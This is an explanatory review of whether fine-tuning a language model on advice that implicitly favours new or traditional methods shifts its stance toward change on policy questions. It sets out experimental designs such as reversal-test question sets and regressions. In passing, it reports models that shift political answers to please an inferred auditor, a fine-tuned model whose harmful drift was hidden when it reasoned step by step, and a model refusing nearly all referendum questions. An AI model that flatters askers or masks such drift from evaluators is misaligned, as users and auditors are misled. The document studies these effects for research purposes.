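# Can fine-tuning on implicitly framed advice change a language model's stance toward change in unrelated policy questions?

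## What the question asks

A large language model learns to write by predicting the next word or word-piece in an enormous body of text. Its developers and customers can then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, to fit it to a job such as customer service or legal research. Fine-tuning can also change answers that have nothing to do with the job. It is an open question whether fine-tuning on everyday advice that implicitly favors the new or the old can change how a model judges public policy.

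For example, two sets of gardening and cooking advice might answer the same questions, one with new methods and the other with traditional ones. When a gardener asks why her tomatoes split on the vine, the answer in the novelty set recommends a buried moisture sensor that few home growers have tried. The answer in the tradition set recommends straw mulch and watering at a regular hour, which growers have relied on for generations. Both remedies would help the tomatoes. The answers about bread crusts, slugs and stock differ in the same way, and neither set mentions politics. Researchers would fine-tune a separate copy of the same model on each set, then ask both copies about transport, schooling and tax, including whether the city should replace fixed bus routes with on-demand minibuses and whether schools should drop final exams.

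If the novelty copy now rates such proposals more favorably and the tradition copy rates them less favorably, the effect of fine-tuning has carried over from advice about tomatoes to questions about tax. No published study appears to have run exactly this experiment. The evidence comes from similar experiments, each of which differs in a way that limits what it can show.

### What fine-tuning does to a model

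A language model uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to compute a probability for every possible next word-piece from the text so far. In supervised fine-tuning, the trainer supplies questions with example answers, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make each piece of those answers more probable. Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the objective is the same as in the original training, except that trainers usually mask the question so that the model learns to produce answers rather than predict what users ask. The adjustments are also smaller. For the open model OLMo 2, the peak step size fell from 3 × 10⁻⁴ in the original training to 1 × 10⁻⁵ in fine-tuning. The procedure makes the model more likely to recommend the moisture sensor but supplies no reason for recommending it.

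Preference training works on pairs of answers to one question, a chosen one and a rejected one. For the tomatoes, the novelty set would mark the sensor as chosen and the mulch as rejected, and the tradition set would swap the labels. A common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), minimises this loss for each pair:

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

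Here $x$ is the question, $y_c$ the chosen answer and $y_r$ the rejected one. $\pi$ gives the probabilities under the model being trained, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gives those under a frozen reference copy. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ sets the balance between fitting the pairs and staying near the reference. The loss falls as the chosen answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) describes using DPO on single values, with a separate run of 4,000 pairs for each of 49 values.

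Either kind of training can adjust all the weights or only a small add-on. Hu and colleagues introduced the usual add-on, the low-rank adapter, in *LoRA* (2021). The trainer freezes each original weight matrix $W$ and learns two thin matrices $A$ and $B$, so the model computes with $W + \gamma BA$, where $\gamma$ is a fixed scale. On the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, this can cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of 10,000. It seems to sacrifice little performance. In experiments for Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, adapters matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized instruction sets. Despite its small size, an adapter modifies matrices that process every prompt, so one trained on text about tomatoes is still applied when the user asks about tax.

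### Why training in one domain can alter answers in another

A language model uses the same weights for every topic. Kaplan (2026) writes in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* that a change in those weights can change behaviour anywhere. Fine-tuning on gardening advice could therefore affect a model's answers to unrelated policy questions, but the size and direction of any effect depend on how the training examples relate to the new question.

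Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, analysed this relation one training step at a time, and Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, set out the general form. After one small step on a training example $x_u$, the model's log-probabilities on some other question $x_o$ change by roughly

$$-\eta \, \mathcal{A}(x_o)\, \mathcal{K}(x_o, x_u)\, \mathcal{G}(x_u)$$

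where $\eta$ is the step size. $\mathcal{G}$ is the gap between what the model currently predicts for the training example and the answer it is supposed to give. $\mathcal{K}$ measures the similarity of the two inputs, and $\mathcal{A}$ keeps the probabilities adding up to one. The similarity that counts is similarity inside the model. Two questions are close when the same adjustment of the weights moves the answers to both, whatever their subjects. So everything turns on whether "sensor or mulch?" and "minibuses or fixed routes?" are close in this sense, and nobody can read that off the wording.

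Because of the gap term, the two copies in the running example need not move by equal amounts in opposite directions. If the starting model would have recommended mulch anyway, training on the tradition set changes it little because there is little gap to close, while training on the novelty set changes it a lot.

The examples also fit more than one lesson. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, trained two models on identical statements of cheese preference, such as a liking for cream cheese over Brie. Before this training, one model had read synthetic documents that attributed these preferences to affordability, and the other had read documents that attributed them to attachment to America. The first model went on to prefer cheaper things in art and transport, while the second endorsed more pro-America positions on economic and cultural questions. The cheese data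 alone were equally consistent with no wider value. Advice about tomatoes is ambiguous in the same way, and in the running example no document supplies the reason for the advice, so what the copy learns would depend on associations the starting model already has.

Another view is that fine-tuning should change little of substance. The 2023 paper *LIMA* proposed the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, which holds that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and abilities in its original training, and that later training mostly selects the format in which it addresses users. Lambert rejects this, pointing out that further training on mathematics problems can raise scores across a range of reasoning tests. The objection is sound, but it concerns abilities. Training on a few hundred pieces of kitchen advice is much closer to the light training *LIMA* described, and the dispute is over whether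 such training shifts values as well as manner.

### Implicit framing

An implicit framing is a consistent slant in how advice is chosen or justified that the text never states as a principle. The slant is a property of the whole set of answers, so a single answer, such as a recommendation of a moisture sensor, hardly shows it. Two hundred answers that all recommend an untried remedy over a proven one have a slant, even if a reader checking them one by one would object to none.

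Training on stated opinions is different from training on implicitly framed advice. "New methods usually beat old ones" states the principle, so a model that later repeats it about schools is only applying what was in its training text. Much of the related research falls between these cases. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) wrote right-leaning, left-leaning and balanced answers to the same 200 economics questions, all in dry academic prose. On the best tax base, the right-leaning answer favours consumption taxes and low rates, and the left-leaning answer favours taxing capital income and wealth. No answer declares an ideology, but the right-leaning and left-leaning answers take sides on policy, so a model trained on them starts much closer to politics than one trained on advice about tomatoes.

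Framing can also appear in the user's prompt. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) reports that politically loaded terms shifted models' answers toward the position those terms signal, even when the substance of the question stayed the same. Political assumptions built into the question had larger effects in all seven models of the main analysis. This kind of framing doesn't change the model's weights, and wording the question neutrally removes its influence. In the gardening sets, by contrast, the framing is present in training and absent from the policy questions.

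Few-shot prompting, which means showing a model examples in its prompt instead of training it on them, is an intermediate case. When Graham and colleagues put five of their training examples in the prompt, the model without fine-tuning reproduced most of the slant on new economics questions but much less of it on other subjects. Fine-tuning could therefore have a strong effect even where prompting has a weak one.

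### Stance toward change

A stance toward change is a general tendency to favour or resist a departure from the present arrangement, whatever its political colour. The philosopher Michael Oakeshott described the resisting end of it in a lecture of 1956, "On Being Conservative". To be conservative, in the passage that Liberty Fund's *On Being a Conservative Philosopher* quotes, is to "prefer the tried to the untried". His subject was a disposition and not "a creed or a doctrine", a point that ISI's foreword to *The Wisdom of Our Ancestors* takes from the opening of the essay. (The psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of values has a similar opposition, between openness to change and conservation.)

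A left–right score does not reliably show a model's stance toward change, even though parties of the right often call themselves conservative. In hard cases, the right often wants a change, such as repealing a recent law, and the left often defends the status quo, such as an old welfare programme. The table gives the movement to expect in the novelty copy if its stance toward change has shifted, and if it has instead taken on the opinions of a typical progressive.

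| Proposal | Kind | Usual support | Support if the stance toward change shifted | Support if the copy turned progressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make city buses free for the first time | change | left | rises | rises |
| Repeal a tax introduced last year | change | right | rises | falls |
| Keep a decades-old welfare programme as it is | status quo | left | falls | rises |
| Keep long-established selective schools | status quo | right | falls | falls |

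The questions on the tax repeal and the welfare programme separate the two explanations, which the questions on free buses and selective schools could not do alone.

The repeal is an ambiguous test item because it departs from the law in force but also returns to an arrangement that people have already lived with. *Oakeshott on Being a Conservative* reproduces a passage in which Oakeshott says that when the present is unsettled, a person of conservative disposition looks to the past for a firmer foothold. A tradition copy might therefore support the repeal because the earlier arrangement has been tried. The definition still classifies the repeal as a change, since it measures change against the arrangement now in force, but a better test item would be a change that the right favours and that has no precedent in the place concerned, such as a first school voucher scheme. The advice sets contain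 the same ambiguity. "Untried" and "different from what you do now" usually coincide in them, but a gardener who has always used sensors departs from habit when she spreads straw, even though straw is a tried method.

Appetite for risk overlaps with stance toward change, since untried methods tend to be uncertain. Oakeshott thought the conservative disposition was strongest where people have much to enjoy and an evident risk of losing it. But when the familiar option is the dangerous one, avoiding risk means accepting change. Some home cooks preserve beans in boiling water, as their grandparents did, which can leave the bacterium that causes botulism alive, so a cautious cook should change the method. Some evidence suggests that training can shift risk preferences separately. In *Meet Dynamic Individual Preferences* (2026), training on 1,000 examples of a single type of preference (risk,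 social, time or decision-making) gave the highest accuracy on that type and generalised poorly to the others. The study did not include stance toward change, so it makes it plausible, but does not show, that training can shift risk preferences without shifting that stance.

Readiness to agree is the trait most easily mistaken for openness to change. If every question has the form "Should the city adopt this?", a fine-tuned copy that has only become more agreeable will seem to favor reform. Also asking whether the city should keep its current policy reveals the mistake, because an agreeable copy answers yes to that too. *Framing the Narrative* makes a similar distinction about its own multiple-choice results, which measure agreement with politically slanted statements and do not isolate a change in policy stance.

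### Possible outcomes

Once both copies have answered the policy questions, five results are possible. Telling them apart requires controls for wording, format and style, and a comparison with the starting model.

Fine-tuning may produce no shift, in which case both copies answer as the starting model does, apart from the variation that appears when one model answers the same question twice. Kaplan measures that variation by comparing two samples from an unchanged model, and argues that a study which finds no shift should state how large a shift it could have missed. A null result can also be due to the test conditions. Kaplan fine-tuned a small reasoning model on medical advice of which up to three-quarters was subtly harmful, and its answers looked no different from those of a model trained on correct advice. With step-by-step reasoning switched off, the same model shifted steadily as the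 harmful share grew.

The answers may show undirected noise, meaning that they shift, but not in a direction the training data would explain. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (Terry, 2026) gives a good example. One copy of a model learned to name teams from the American coasts as its favourites, and another learned to name teams from the South. Both copies then gave political ratings that were far from the starting model's but mostly similar to each other, with more support for gun rights alongside support for abortion. Terry suggests that the copies may have learned to voice opinions, which the starting model usually disclaims having, or may have become less coherent. If the novelty and tradition copies shifted in the same way as each other, the slant of the advice would not be the cause.

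Imitated style is harder to spot. The novelty copy might write about property tax in the eager, let's-try-it tone of its gardening answers but still choose the same policies as before. A judge who scores free text could mistake that tone for a policy view. Something similar happened when Graham and colleagues instructed a model to adopt an economist's persona. The tone changed strongly, sometimes enough to produce high scores, but the underlying ideology shifted less coherently.

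The copy may also adopt a partisan persona, answering as a recognisable kind of person with that person's politics. If many examples in the novelty set mention oat milk, induction hobs and rooftop beds, their author starts to sound like a young city-dweller, and the copy may adopt such a person's opinions on transport. Graham and colleagues think a similar process explains part of their results. A persona's views do not always match one party's. Their model trained on a snobbish professor's defence of classical music gave right-leaning answers on transgender people and left-leaning ones on the environment.

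The remaining possibility is that fine-tuning transfers a stance toward change. The novelty copy would then become more favourable to free buses and the tax repeal, and less favourable to the welfare programme and the selective schools. The tradition copy would shift the opposite way, or at least not in the same direction. To count as value transfer, the shift must extend to subjects absent from the training data and persist across changes of wording, style and format. It can be small, and it may be mixed with a borrowed tone or a trace of persona. In that case, an evaluation would need to establish how much of the shift remains after accounting for them.

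## How to tell a transferred value from an imitated style

If the novelty copy recommends free buses and the starting model did not, that alone is weak evidence that a value has changed, because almost any fine-tuning can disturb a model's answers. A better test compares the two copies with each other. They have the same starting model, list of questions and amount of training, and differ only in the slant of the advice, so side effects common to both cancel out. In the sports-team study, the two copies moved mostly together, so comparing just one of them with the starting model could have made a shared side effect look like a transferred value. The starting model still helps show which copy moved, since one of them may have had little to learn.

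The two training sets need the same tone, length and vocabulary. If the novelty answers are chatty and the tradition answers are formal, a difference on tax policy could come from register, because people who write casually may differ in their politics from people who write formally. As a check, researchers can blank out the names of the remedies and see whether a reader, or a simple text classifier, can still sort the answers into their sets. For a stronger test, they can train four copies of the model, one for each combination of slant (novelty or tradition) and register (casual or academic), and see whether the slant has the same effect in both registers. Even then, the remedies have associations of their own. A moisture sensor suggests a gadget lover, so the novelty set should also include untried methods that need no gadget, such as an unfamiliar way of pruning.

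Tone can also affect how free text is scored. Forced-choice questions, where the model picks a listed option, avoid this problem but measure something narrow. In *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, Nair and Wang (2025) compared the values implied by models' short decisions on everyday dilemmas with those implied by their long answers, in which the models had been told to put the arguments they valued most first. The two sets of preferences correlated only weakly, perhaps partly because the order of arguments is a rough guide to what a model favours. Still, a shift in forced choices doesn't guarantee a shift in the long answers that people read, so a careful study would measure both.

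### The reversal test

None of this distinguishes a preference for change from a preference for free buses. The most useful idea for doing so comes from moral philosophy. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) set out to diagnose status quo bias, which they define as an inappropriate preference for an option because it preserves the status quo. Their main example was enhancing human intelligence. Many people judge that raising intelligence would have bad consequences overall. Most of them would also judge that lowering it would be bad, which commits them to the view that the present level happens to be about right.

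The test generalises this. When someone thinks it would be bad to move a quantity in one direction, the test is to ask them about moving it in the other. If they think that would be bad too, they need to explain why the present value can't be improved on. The reasoning is that a quantity with a wide range of possible values has few local optima, meaning values from which every small step makes things worse, so it would be a coincidence if the present value were one of them. For example, a councillor who opposes both raising and lowering a €2 bus fare should be able to explain why €2 is better than a slightly higher or lower fare.

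There is often an explanation, and two that Bostrom and Ord discuss matter for bus fares: the cost of the transition and the risk of a bad result. New ticket machines may cost more than a better fare would bring in. Bostrom and Ord add a double reversal test to address such replies. In a bus version, a temporary national levy is about to push the fare from €2 to €3, and the town introduces a €1 subsidy to hold it at €2. Years later the levy ends, and the fare will fall to €1 unless the town withdraws the subsidy. If the councillor approves of the subsidy and would not withdraw it, there is a strong initial case that a €1 fare would have been better all along. The councillor has already weighed costs and risks in making both judgments.

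Experiments on people have used a related method, holding the options fixed and varying which one is the present arrangement. Bostrom and Ord describe a survey that asked Californian electricity customers to choose among six combinations of reliability and price. In the group that already had much more reliable service, 60.2% chose to keep it and 5.7% chose the other group's cheaper, less reliable service. In the group with unreliable service, 58.3% chose to keep it and 5.8% chose the reliable one. However, the customers may have preferred their own service because they had arranged their lives around it. A researcher testing a language model can avoid this problem by randomly choosing which option the question describes as the present arrangement.

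The test changes in three ways when it is applied to models' answers instead of people's arguments. First, free travel against a fare is a choice between two options, so the argument about local optima no longer applies, but it is still useful to ask the question from both sides. Second, the bias can also be toward change. A model with a strong bias of that kind would recommend abolishing fares in a town that has them and introducing them in a town that doesn't. Third, a single model may favour the present arrangement for a good reason, such as the cost of ticket machines. That cost is the same whichever copy of the model answers, so it can't explain a difference between the two copies unless the training changed how heavily they weigh it.

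### One policy in four questions

The adapted test uses two towns that are identical except for their bus fares. In one, buses are free and the council is considering a proposal to charge a fare. In the other, buses charge a fare and the council is considering a proposal to make them free. Each town has one question about adopting the proposal and one about keeping the present arrangement. The table shows how three simple kinds of model would answer.

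| Question | Progressive partisan | Pro-change model | Merely agreeable model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buses are free. Should the town adopt a fare? | no | yes | yes |
| Buses are free. Should the town keep them free? | yes | no | yes |
| Buses charge a fare. Should the town adopt free travel? | yes | yes | yes |
| Buses charge a fare. Should the town keep the fare? | no | no | yes |

All three models answer yes to the question a researcher would probably think of first, whether a town with fares should make its buses free. The partisan and the pro-change model differ only in their answers about the town with free buses. A conservative partisan would answer yes, no, no, yes, going down the table, and a model with a habit of refusing would answer no to all four questions.

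Two existing papers use parts of this design. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) pairs each policy statement with an opposing one, such as mandatory sex education and sex education left to parents' discretion. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) does the same with questions, asking whether men and women should have the same rights and then whether men should have more. These pairs can reveal a model that agrees with everything, but they don't specify which option is already in force, so they can't isolate the model's stance toward change.

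Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, put 48 real Swiss federal referendums to nine models. One refused to answer nearly all of them in the main condition. Two others, Grok and Mistral, rejected a large majority of the proposals. Grok voted yes on 3 of the 48, rejecting 91% of the proposals where yes was the progressive side and 94% of those where yes was the conservative side. For Mistral the figures were 78% and 88%. Barmettler calls this change-aversion and not a left–right bias, and at least the evidence against a left–right bias is convincing.

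The first half is less certain. A ballot asks whether to accept a proposal, so voting no keeps the existing law. A model that tends to answer no to any question would produce the same record. Mistral also voted yes on 17% of the proposals in German and 82% in Romansh, although it refused many of the Romansh questions. A settled dislike of change should not depend so much on the language. Asking "Should Switzerland keep its present law?" would have distinguished the two explanations.

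The four bus questions also have a weakness, because the words "adopt" and "keep" are cues. If the novelty set is full of phrases like "try" and "switch to", the novelty copy might have learned to endorse sentences containing such words, and it would then answer exactly like the pro-change model. Each town therefore needs one more question that avoids "adopt" and "keep": "Which should the town have next year, free buses or a fare?" Only the background fact about the town then shows which option is new. Half the prompts should list the options in the opposite order, in case the model tends to pick whichever comes first.

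### Estimating the transfer effect

With many policies, a regression can separate the influences that the table shows in pure form:

$$\text{support} = b_0 + b_1\,\text{change} + b_2\,\text{political lean} + b_3\,\text{agreement wording}$$

For each policy the researcher picks one option to follow, such as free buses, and scores an answer 1 if it favours that option and 0 if it doesn't. The other variables each take the value +½ or −½:

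- Change is +½ where the option would be new and −½ where it is already in force.
- Political lean is +½ if the left usually supports the option and −½ if the right does.
- Agreement wording is +½ where a yes favours the option and −½ where a no does.

With this coding, and equal numbers of questions of each kind, every coefficient is a difference between two averages. The coefficient $b_1$ measures how much more support an option gets for being new. The progressive partisan has $b_2 = 1$ and zero for the other two coefficients, the pro-change model has $b_1 = 1$, and the agreeable model has $b_3 = 1$. The policy list must include options that the right favours, such as school vouchers, both in places that have them and in places that don't. Questions about free buses alone can't separate $b_2$ from $b_0$, because free travel leans left in all four of them.

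The transfer effect is the difference in $b_1$ between the two training arms:

$$T = b_1^{\text{novelty}} - b_1^{\text{tradition}}$$

These numbers are invented to show the calculation. Suppose the tradition copy supports options 44% of the time when they would be new and 56% of the time when they are already in force, so its $b_1$ is −0.12. The novelty copy's figures are 54% and 46%, so its $b_1$ is 0.08. The transfer effect is the difference, 0.20. If the starting model had a $b_1$ of −0.08, then 0.16 of that effect comes from the novelty copy and only 0.04 from the tradition copy, because the starting model already favored options in force.

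Suppose a less careful researcher asks only whether a town with fares should make its buses free. With $b_0 = 0.50$, the novelty copy answers yes 62% of the time (0.50 + 0.04 + 0.10 − 0.02), compared with 52% for the tradition copy. The table compares this novelty copy with two others, also invented, that would give the same answer for different reasons.

| Invented copy | $b_1$ | $b_2$ | $b_3$ | Yes to free buses | Transfer effect |
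|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tradition copy | −0.12 | 0.20 | −0.04 | 52% | (comparison) |
| Novelty copy, more open to change | 0.08 | 0.20 | −0.04 | 62% | 0.20 |
| Novelty copy, more progressive | −0.12 | 0.40 | −0.04 | 62% | 0 |
| Novelty copy, more agreeable | −0.12 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 62% | 0 |

A study should also check whether a positive transfer effect extends to right-wing changes. If the novelty copy became more supportive of left-wing changes but no more supportive of right-wing ones, such as a first voucher scheme, $b_1$ and $b_2$ would rise by the same amount and the regression would still report a transfer effect. Support for right-wing changes rises only if $b_1$ rises by more than $b_2$, so the study should report the difference between the two increases separately.

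The amount of evidence depends far more on the number of policies than on the number of answers, because a thousand answers about buses mostly show how the model responds to questions about buses. For example, *Framing the Narrative* reports a wording effect for the model Command A that had a p-value of 0.017 when the analysis treated each combination of topic and country as independent, and 0.102 when it allowed for the dependence between results on the same topic.

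### How far wording moves political answers

A transferred value should survive rewording, which is a demanding requirement for language models. The best-known demonstration, now dated, is *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024). It tested models of the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generation on the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire of 62 propositions with four answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Most earlier studies had instructed models to pick one of the four. Without that instruction, every model often declined to choose an answer, and several GPT models hardly ever chose one.

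Another experiment changed only the opening question, for instance from "What is your opinion" to "What is your view". GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers on 23 of the 62 propositions and Mistral 7B on 14. The overall scores moved by more than the gap between Joe Biden's and Donald Trump's scores on the same test. When the two models wrote free text instead of picking an option, they switched sides on roughly one proposition in three, always from agreement to disagreement. This suggests that the multiple-choice format produced some of the agreement.

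Those models are long obsolete. *Framing the Narrative* examined the same question in ten newer ones, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, on ten contentious topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. In one treatment, the researchers wrote pairs of questions that differed only in loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". In another, they wrote separate questions based on opposing assumptions, for example that immigrants pay more in taxes than they receive, or that immigration depresses wages. The models answered both on a five-point scale and in short written answers. Three of the ten models scored the written answers without being told which model had produced them or under which treatment.

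Averaged over all ten models and both formats, the loaded terms moved the answers by 0.74 points and the assumptions by 1.14. In free text, the assumptions had the larger effect in every model, but in multiple choice the terms had the larger effect in five of the seven open-weight models. Changing only the terms moved the answer to the other side of the issue in 16.9% of pairs for the open-weight models and 4.2% for the three closed models. Among the closed models, GPT-6 Luna switched sides in 20.9% of multiple-choice pairs, and the other two in at most 0.9%. So wording still affects the answers, but in some current models it rarely changes which side they are on.

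These effects are large compared with any that a fine-tuning study is likely to look for. The five-point scale is four points long, so 0.74 points is about 18% of its length, nearly as much as the invented transfer effect of 0.20. Both copies get the same questions, so the effect of wording cancels out unless fine-tuning has made one copy more sensitive to wording than the other. To check for this, a study can ask each question in many ways ("free buses", "taxpayer-funded buses", "buses without fares") and estimate the transfer effect separately for each. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) goes further by varying the task. It asks a model five direct questions about each politician's post, covering agreement and support among other things, and uses two open settings in which the model replies to the post or comments on it. An effect that appears in only one of seven such settings is unlikely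 to reflect a transferred value.

The agreement term needs the same caution, because its sign is hard to predict. People tend to agree with whatever a survey puts to them. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, expected models to do the same but found that they tended to answer no. In English, turning a neutral choice between two labels into a yes/no question raised the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203%, depending on the model. For four of the five models, the noes also increased when the question was "Do you disagree?", where a no expresses agreement. There was no clear pattern in German or Polish, and all the texts were legal ones. By contrast, in the multiple-choice part of *Framing the Narrative*, the open-weight models on average agreed with both of two opposed sets of assumptions in 19.9% of the topic and country combinations. Correcting for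 an assumed tendency to agree could easily push the estimate the wrong way. It is safer to ask both versions and estimate $b_3$ from the answers.

A model's answers also depend on who seems to be asking. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, kept survey questions fixed and added a sentence in which the asker identified as a conservative Republican. Across 500 partisan questions, this reduced the share of answers closer to Democrats than to Republicans from 70–77% to 14–43% across the six models. A progressive asker changed the answers much less. This may partly be because models already assume that an unidentified asker wants left-leaning answers. When the researchers asked what such an asker wanted to hear, the models chose the option favored by Democrats 75% of the time.

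Training on cheerful advice about untried methods might leave a copy's own leanings unchanged but lead it to assume that the user wants to hear about something new. That could explain almost any result in the bus experiment. To test for this, researchers can describe the user in some prompts, for example as a retired bus driver who likes things as they are or a founder who likes to experiment. If the copies stop differing when the user's wishes are explicit, the training probably changed their assumptions about the user.

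### Costs, reasons and actions

Most survey questions attach no consequences to either answer, so a weak habit can settle the choice. Adding a price shows how strong the preference is. In an experiment in *Mimicry without understanding* (2026), ChatGPT favoured the currency that humans prefer, but less so as the preference became more expensive. Only 17.0% of the agents acted on it when doing so halved the expected value of the choice. Some decline is normal, since people also give up real preferences when the price rises. The useful measure is how much a copy will give up for its preference. Researchers could raise the yearly cost of the on-demand minibuses until a copy stops recommending them, do the same for a town that already has minibuses and might go back to fixed routes, and compare the two copies' limits. Because the model doesn't bear these hypothetical costs, the test only shows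 how a copy trades one consideration against another.

Reasons help to rule out the possibility that a copy has learned only isolated answers. Suppose the novelty copy recommends free buses because the town would learn something from trying them. The same reason should count in favour of a trial fare in the town where buses are free. If the copy then opposes the fare because poor passengers would suffer, its first explanation did not guide its choices, and $b_2$ is the likelier source of its answer. The test is whether a reason given in one case predicts the choice in another, however well the copy writes. In the Deep Value Benchmark, a related test, values and surface preferences are paired in the training examples and separated only in the test questions. Explanations are limited evidence because a model's stated reasons can differ from the computation behind its answer. Törnberg and Schimmel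 give the same caution about their own results.

A model's statements may also fail to predict what it does when it has to make a decision. Barmettler gave 66 models a Swiss election questionnaire and found them left of the parliament's centre. When eight leading models voted on real referendums, they agreed most with parties of the centre and centre-right. A model's position on the questionnaire did not predict the direction of its votes, though eight models are too few to rule out a modest link. The two tests also used different answer scales, but Barmettler checked that this difference alone could not have produced the change in political direction. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) looks for similar gaps between stated and revealed preferences by putting a general choice into particular situations. For attitudes to risk, it uses 6 basic prompts and 39 situational ones.

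A one-word vote is still close to a statement, so testing a copy as an assistant to council staff would give better evidence. It might sort forty proposals into those for next month's agenda and those that can wait, or divide a fixed budget between repairs and pilot schemes, with no prompt mentioning change or tradition. If the novelty copy puts more untried schemes from both left and right on its agendas, the shift affects what it does, which a difference in tone can't explain.

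### Whether it is all imitation

One objection is that a model trained to predict human text only ever imitates, so a "transferred value" is just another imitated pattern. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) is the best-known statement of this idea. It distinguishes the simulator, meaning the underlying model and the procedure that samples words from it, from the characters the simulator can produce. According to the paper, a character can seem to have preferences, but the dialogue agent has none of its own because "it is role-play all the way down". *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) makes a similar criticism of research on scheming by AI systems, arguing that talk of a model's beliefs and goals is contested when prompts can draw many different identities from the same model.

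The objection may be right about what models are, but the distinction would still matter because it affects the answers a model gives. Imitating an enthusiastic tone changes only the adjectives in a recommendation, whereas imitating a preference for novelty changes what the copy recommends to the town where buses are already free. The role-play paper itself concedes that once role-play has real effects, the difference between an agent that acts for itself and one that plays at it "starts to look a little moot".

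A more ambitious reply defines values so that a model could have them. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes dispositionalism as the view that to desire something is to have a suitable set of dispositions across actual and possible circumstances. The narrow version includes only dispositions to behave and to enter other mental states, while the wide version adds dispositions to have conscious experiences. On the narrow view, a copy that favours the new across topics, wordings, trade-offs and tasks would have much of what a value requires, however it acquired the disposition. People also acquire many of their values by imitation. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) require internal representations as well as dispositions to act, and a questionnaire cannot establish that a model has such representations.

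This reply does not address whether a model wants anything in the sense that involves experience, which a defender of the wide version will consider the most important part. The philosopher David Chalmers avoids that dispute with the term "quasi-desire". According to *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025), he defines it the way interpretivists, who attribute mental states on the basis of patterns of behaviour, define desire itself, but he offers the definition only as a stipulation about how to use the new term.

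It is also unclear what would have the value. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, ties quasi-agents to individual conversation threads rather than to the model. If he is right, the novelty copy has no stance of its own but produces many short-lived quasi-agents, one per conversation, and the transfer effect describes their average stance.

The definition also leaves open how widely a disposition must hold. A copy might favour change on forty policies out of fifty, but stop doing so whenever the asker sounds conservative. Röttger and colleagues placed the models they tested between a single stable persona and an unlimited range of characters, and recommended making claims about particular settings rather than about a model's values in general. For the bus experiment, that means naming the topics, wordings and askers for which the effect held.

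## Reasons to expect a shift: theory and surveys of people

The novelty set teaches a copy which remedy to recommend for split tomatoes, but not how far the preference for new remedies extends. A preference for new methods in gardening and a preference for new things in general would both lead it to recommend the moisture sensor, but only the general preference would also lead it to favour on-demand minibuses.

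### Breadth as an inference problem

Imagine a reader who sees only the novelty set and tries to work out what its author prefers. Under the narrow hypothesis, the author favours new methods in gardening and has no leaning elsewhere. Under the broad hypothesis, the author favours the new everywhere. Bayes' rule gives the odds between them after reading:

$$\frac{P(\text{broad} \mid \text{data})}{P(\text{narrow} \mid \text{data})} = \frac{P(\text{data} \mid \text{broad})}{P(\text{data} \mid \text{narrow})} \times \frac{P(\text{broad})}{P(\text{narrow})}$$

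The first fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. Suppose, with invented numbers, that any gardening answer has a 90% chance of recommending the newer remedy under both hypotheses. Each such recommendation then multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.9 = 1, so even two hundred of them leave the odds unchanged. A reader who gave the broad hypothesis a 20% chance at the start still gives it 20% at the end, and has learned nothing about the author's views on buses. The reader does learn about the author's views on gardening. If the author had no leaning there, each answer would have only a 50% chance of recommending the newer remedy, so each one that does counts against that possibility by a factor of 1.8, and the reader soon becomes certain that the author favors newer remedies.

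The prior therefore sets the size of the shift. If an author without a leaning supports a new policy half the time, the reader should expect support of 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 58%. With a prior of 80% for the broad hypothesis, the figure is 82%. The same training set could raise support by 8 points or by 32. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) documents this problem in fields from medical imaging to language processing, where one training procedure can produce many models that do equally well in the training domain but behave very differently outside it.

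Examples from a second domain distinguish the narrow hypothesis from the broad one. Suppose the set also contains answers about home repairs. Each of these answers has a 50% chance of recommending the newer method under the narrow hypothesis and still has a 90% chance under the broad one.

| Added answers about home repairs | Likelihood ratio | Chance of the broad hypothesis | Expected support for a new policy |
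|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 20% | 58% |
| Five, all for the newer method | 19 | 83% | 83% |
| Ten, all for the newer method | 357 | 99% | 90% |
| Ten, half for the newer and half for the older | 0.006 | 0.2% | 50% |

Ten answers are enough to decide between these two hypotheses, whichever is right. They don't rule out a third, "favour new methods around the house", which fits tomatoes and leaking taps equally well and also has no implication for buses. A designer who wants to rule it out needs examples from outside the home.

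There is also an argument for the narrow hypothesis. In the number game, a psychology task where people guess a rule from example numbers, 2 and 8 are stronger evidence for "powers of two" than for "even numbers". *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025) models this with the size principle, which favours the more specific rule because the examples would be a coincidence under the wider one. By the same reasoning, an author who favours the new in ten equally common subjects would be unlikely to write two hundred answers about gardening alone. Each answer would multiply the odds of the narrow hypothesis by ten. But this argument only works if the choice of subject counts as evidence, and with the questions masked in fine-tuning, that choice contributes nothing directly to the loss.

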